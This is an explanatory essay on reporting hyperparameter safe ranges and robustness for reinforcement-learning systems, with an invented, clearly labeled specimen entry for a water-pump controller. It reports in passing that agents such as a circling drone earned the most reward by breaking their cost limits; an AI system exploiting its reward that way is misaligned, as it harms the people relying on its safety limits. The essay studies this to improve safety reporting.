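A single score can hide a much larger difference in safety. The circling drone that Chemingui and colleagues trained was safe with a penalty cap of 5 but far over its cost budget with a cap of 2. A report that gave only the result at 5 would be accurate, but an engineer who later lowered the cap to increase reward would have no warning. Engineers will want to make such adjustments because conditions in use eventually differ from those in development. A published range would show them which adjustments someone had tested.

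Developers often already have much of the data they need from tuning. Adkins and colleagues point out that their sensitivity analysis needs no computing beyond an ordinary tuning sweep. Omi and colleagues released the scores and hyperparameters of every policy they trained, and they recommend that authors report the search space, the search method, the number of trials, the rule for picking the winner and the hyperparameters that matter most.

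Researchers commonly run one hyperparameter setting with several random seeds and report the variation between runs. In the data from Omi and colleagues, changing the hyperparameters made a bigger difference than changing the seed in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, or 83% without outliers. Error bars based only on seeds therefore leave out what is usually the larger source of variation. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources were about equal, so the omission matters less while the setting stays close to the best one.

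A tuning sweep is not enough for a safety report because it covers only the development environment, and many developers record only reward. Developers would also have to count violations during the sweep and repeat part of it under changed conditions.

### Developers could choose flattering tests

A robustness figure depends on which values and environments the developer tests. Suppose a system works well only at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. In a search from 0.000001 to 0.01, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, 25% of the settings would work well. If the developer searched only from 0.0001 to 0.01, 50% would work well, although the system is the same.

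Developers could also select environments that improve their robustness figure. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random groups of 10 to 20 datasets from a set of 57 continuous-control datasets. For each of three algorithms, they found groups of 10 to 12 datasets that ranked it first. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of the groups of 10 and 15% of the groups of 20. They were ranking algorithms, but the same kind of selection could be used for a robustness figure. Adding easy environments would also improve the figure, though Adkins and colleagues expect their common scale to partly counteract this.

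Reporting the safe range, instead of the share of good settings, removes most of the problem with search ranges. "Safe from 0.0001 to 0.001" stays true however wide the search was, provided that the developer tested values beyond both ends and found them unsafe. The spacing of the tested values still limits how precisely the ends are known. For ordinary tuning, Omi and colleagues checked for searches that were too narrow by comparing how often the best 10% of trials and all trials had a value near the edge of the search range. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that there were no better settings just outside the range.

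It is harder to stop developers from choosing favorable test environments. A buyer or regulator could name the shifts to test, based on what has changed at similar sites before. Some room for selection would remain, but the same is true of accuracy, which the AI Act requires developers to declare even though they can pick an easy test set.

### Poor systems and harmless losses

A system that performs badly at every setting has a low sensitivity score, so it can look robust. Töpperwien and colleagues address this with a second measure, the share of settings that reach a fixed level of success. On Scene, 25% of CRL's settings came within 20% of its best result, but none reached a success rate of 0.5, while at least 66% of GCIQL's settings did.

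Safety also has to be judged against a fixed standard, but usefulness must be measured alongside it, because a delivery robot that never leaves its dock has no collisions at any setting and makes no deliveries.

Losing reward is also different from causing harm. Agents such as the circling drone earned the most reward when they broke their limits, so a regulator who required a sensitivity score based on reward could encourage violations. The report should list violations separately, even though this makes testing more expensive.

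The extra testing is needed to measure rare violations. If a tester sees no violations in n independent runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation therefore takes 300 clean runs for every setting and condition, and showing that fewer than 0.1% do takes 3,000. A developer can do this many runs in a fast simulator but rarely in a real building, and the simulated results are only as accurate as the simulator.

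No one has shown that a wide safe range in development leads to fewer violations after a real change. Adkins, Töpperwien, Omi and their colleagues did not test this. A direct experiment would train many agents that score equally well but have safe ranges of different widths, change the environment, and compare their violations. Until someone runs it, a safe range measured only under development conditions is weak evidence about other conditions. Ranges measured under named shifts are more informative because they don't rely on the assumption that a wide range in development means fewer violations after a change.

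### The cost for large models

The largest sensitivity studies use small networks. Adkins and colleagues needed about 4.5 years on a single graphics processor for 4.3 million runs, about half a minute per run. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million processor-hours, about six hours per policy. A company that spends months training one large model on thousands of processors can't repeat the training hundreds of times.

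Even much smaller systems have too many hyperparameters for a full sweep to be practical. Adkins and colleagues counted three in the Q-learning algorithm of 1989, 24 in PPO and 34 in Agent57, a game-playing agent from 2020. Testing five values for each of PPO's 24 would require about 60 million billion combinations.

Developers can avoid most of this cost by varying only the constants that still affect behavior after release, such as a sampling temperature or a decision threshold, which can be changed without training. Larsen's refusal tests used 4,380 replies per model at each temperature, so testing four temperatures cost four times as much as testing one, which is affordable for many products.

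Testing learning rates takes more compute, but a developer doesn't have to start each run from the beginning. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every setting in a phase from the same saved network, so the later phases show how each setting affects an agent that has already learned. The developer of a system that keeps learning could do the same with the released version. The runs would have to be long, because in Mesbahi and colleagues' experiments, short trials favored settings that later made agents collapse.

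There may be no affordable way to test the constants used in the original training of a very large model. Results from a smaller model would help only if the best values carried over, which they often don't when the amount of data changes. The developer could state the values and report that nobody tested the alternatives.

### Stress tests and frozen systems

A stress test runs the complete system, with its released settings, under difficult conditions. If the system passes, a buyer may not care how it would have behaved with other settings. For a frozen system whose settings nobody can change, this is a good argument, and a developer who can run only one kind of test should choose stress tests.

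The case for also testing other settings is stronger when someone can adjust the system, because a failed stress test doesn't show which constant to change or by how much. If the system passes, the test still doesn't show whether the released value was close to failing.

The two kinds of test sometimes overlap. A softmax policy depends on its ratings divided by the temperature, so testing a frozen policy at half and double its normal temperature also shows how it would behave if all its ratings doubled or halved. Most other changes, including new hazards, require a stress test.

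Another objection is that a frozen system no longer uses its learning rate. Operators could not act on a safe range for it, so the report should leave the range out. The learning rate still belongs in the development record, because it can affect how well the frozen policy handles a shift and will matter again if the developer retrains. Under *Annex IV*, developers must document and test retraining that they planned in advance.

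Even for a frozen system, a safe range can become outdated when another component changes. In the method QRL, Töpperwien and colleagues replaced the step that turns estimates into a policy, which also required adding a model of how the environment responds. The share of settings that performed near the best in the medium maze fell from 59% to 2%. Changing the same step left two other methods about as robust or fragile as before. Developers can't know in advance how their system will respond, so they should repeat the tests after any such change.

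### A specimen entry

The controller in the entry below and **all of its numbers are invented**. It runs the pumps that supply a town with water. It keeps learning after release, and its reward is the negative of the electricity it uses. A violation is any period of more than five minutes in which water pressure is below a required minimum or above the pipes' safe maximum. Fewer than 1% of month-long runs may contain a violation.

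Three constants remain active after release. For each one, the table shows the range of values that keeps violations under the limit while the other two stay at their released values.

| Constant | Released value | Normal conditions | Demand 30% higher | Worn pump, 15% less output | Sensor reads 0.3 bar too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate | 0.02 | 0–0.06 | 0–0.03 | 0.01–0.04 | None |
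| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.01–0.2 | 0.03–0.2 | 0.03–0.1 | None |
| Safety margin above minimum pressure (bar) | 0.3 | 0.1–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 |

The developer tested seven values of each of the three constants, which makes 19 settings because the released setting appears in all three sets. Simulating 300 months for each setting under each of four conditions took 22,800 runs. At one minute per run, 100 processors would finish in about four hours. A value passed only if all 300 runs in each condition were free of violations. A setting with a true violation rate of 0.5% would fail this strict rule 78% of the time in a single condition, so the real safe ranges may be wider.

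The released settings are safe in the first three conditions but not with the faulty sensor, which makes the controller overestimate the pressure. Changing the exploration rate or learning rate alone would not help. With a safety margin of 0.4, the controller is safe in all four conditions. The developer had tuned it on electricity use and released it with a margin of 0.3 because that was slightly cheaper to run. A buyer who saw only the results for normal conditions would have no reason to ask for 0.4.

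| Shift | Alarm | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 30% higher | Daily demand is more than 25% above the yearly average | 1 day |
| Worn pump | Electricity per cubic meter rises by 10% over a week | 1 week |
| Sensor reads too high | No automatic alarm; staff compare the sensor with a separate gauge every month | Up to 1 month |

The sensor fault is the silent failure in this entry because the pressure alarm uses the same sensor as the controller. The waterworks could install a second sensor, raise the margin to 0.4, or do both.

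The engineer on duty may set the margin anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 without approval. The control manager must approve a lower margin or any change to the exploration rate. Only the developer may change the learning rate, and only after repeating the tests. Nobody may change two constants at once on the real system. A margin of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.06 are each safe in normal conditions when changed alone, but the developer never tested them together. The entry expires after 12 months, or earlier if the developer replaces the controller's network or the waterworks installs different pumps.
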